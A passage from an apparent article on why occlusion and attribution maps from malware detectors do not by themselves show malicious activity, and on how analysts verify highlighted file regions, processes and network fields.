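None of these tests shows whether a program is malicious. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting* (Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes low-level explanations, which identify characteristics of a file, from high-level ones, which identify malicious activities. An occlusion map of a file is low-level at best. To identify an activity from the map, an analyst has to follow the usual stages of malware analysis, examining the file's fixed properties, then its behaviour when it runs, and then its code.

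An analyst checks a highlighted region of a file by finding which function uses those bytes and what it does with them. For a process, the analyst checks what started it, which files it changed and where it sent data. For network traffic, the analyst decodes the highlighted fields and asks whether they describe the attack or the equipment that recorded it.

Bhusal and colleagues warn that adversaries can also manipulate explanations, so a harmless-looking attribution map isn't enough reason to close an alert. If the highlighted part is harmless, the alert may be false, or the detector may have caught real malware through a shortcut. In either case, the analyst still has to examine the rest of the file or machine and should report the highlighted feature to the engineers.
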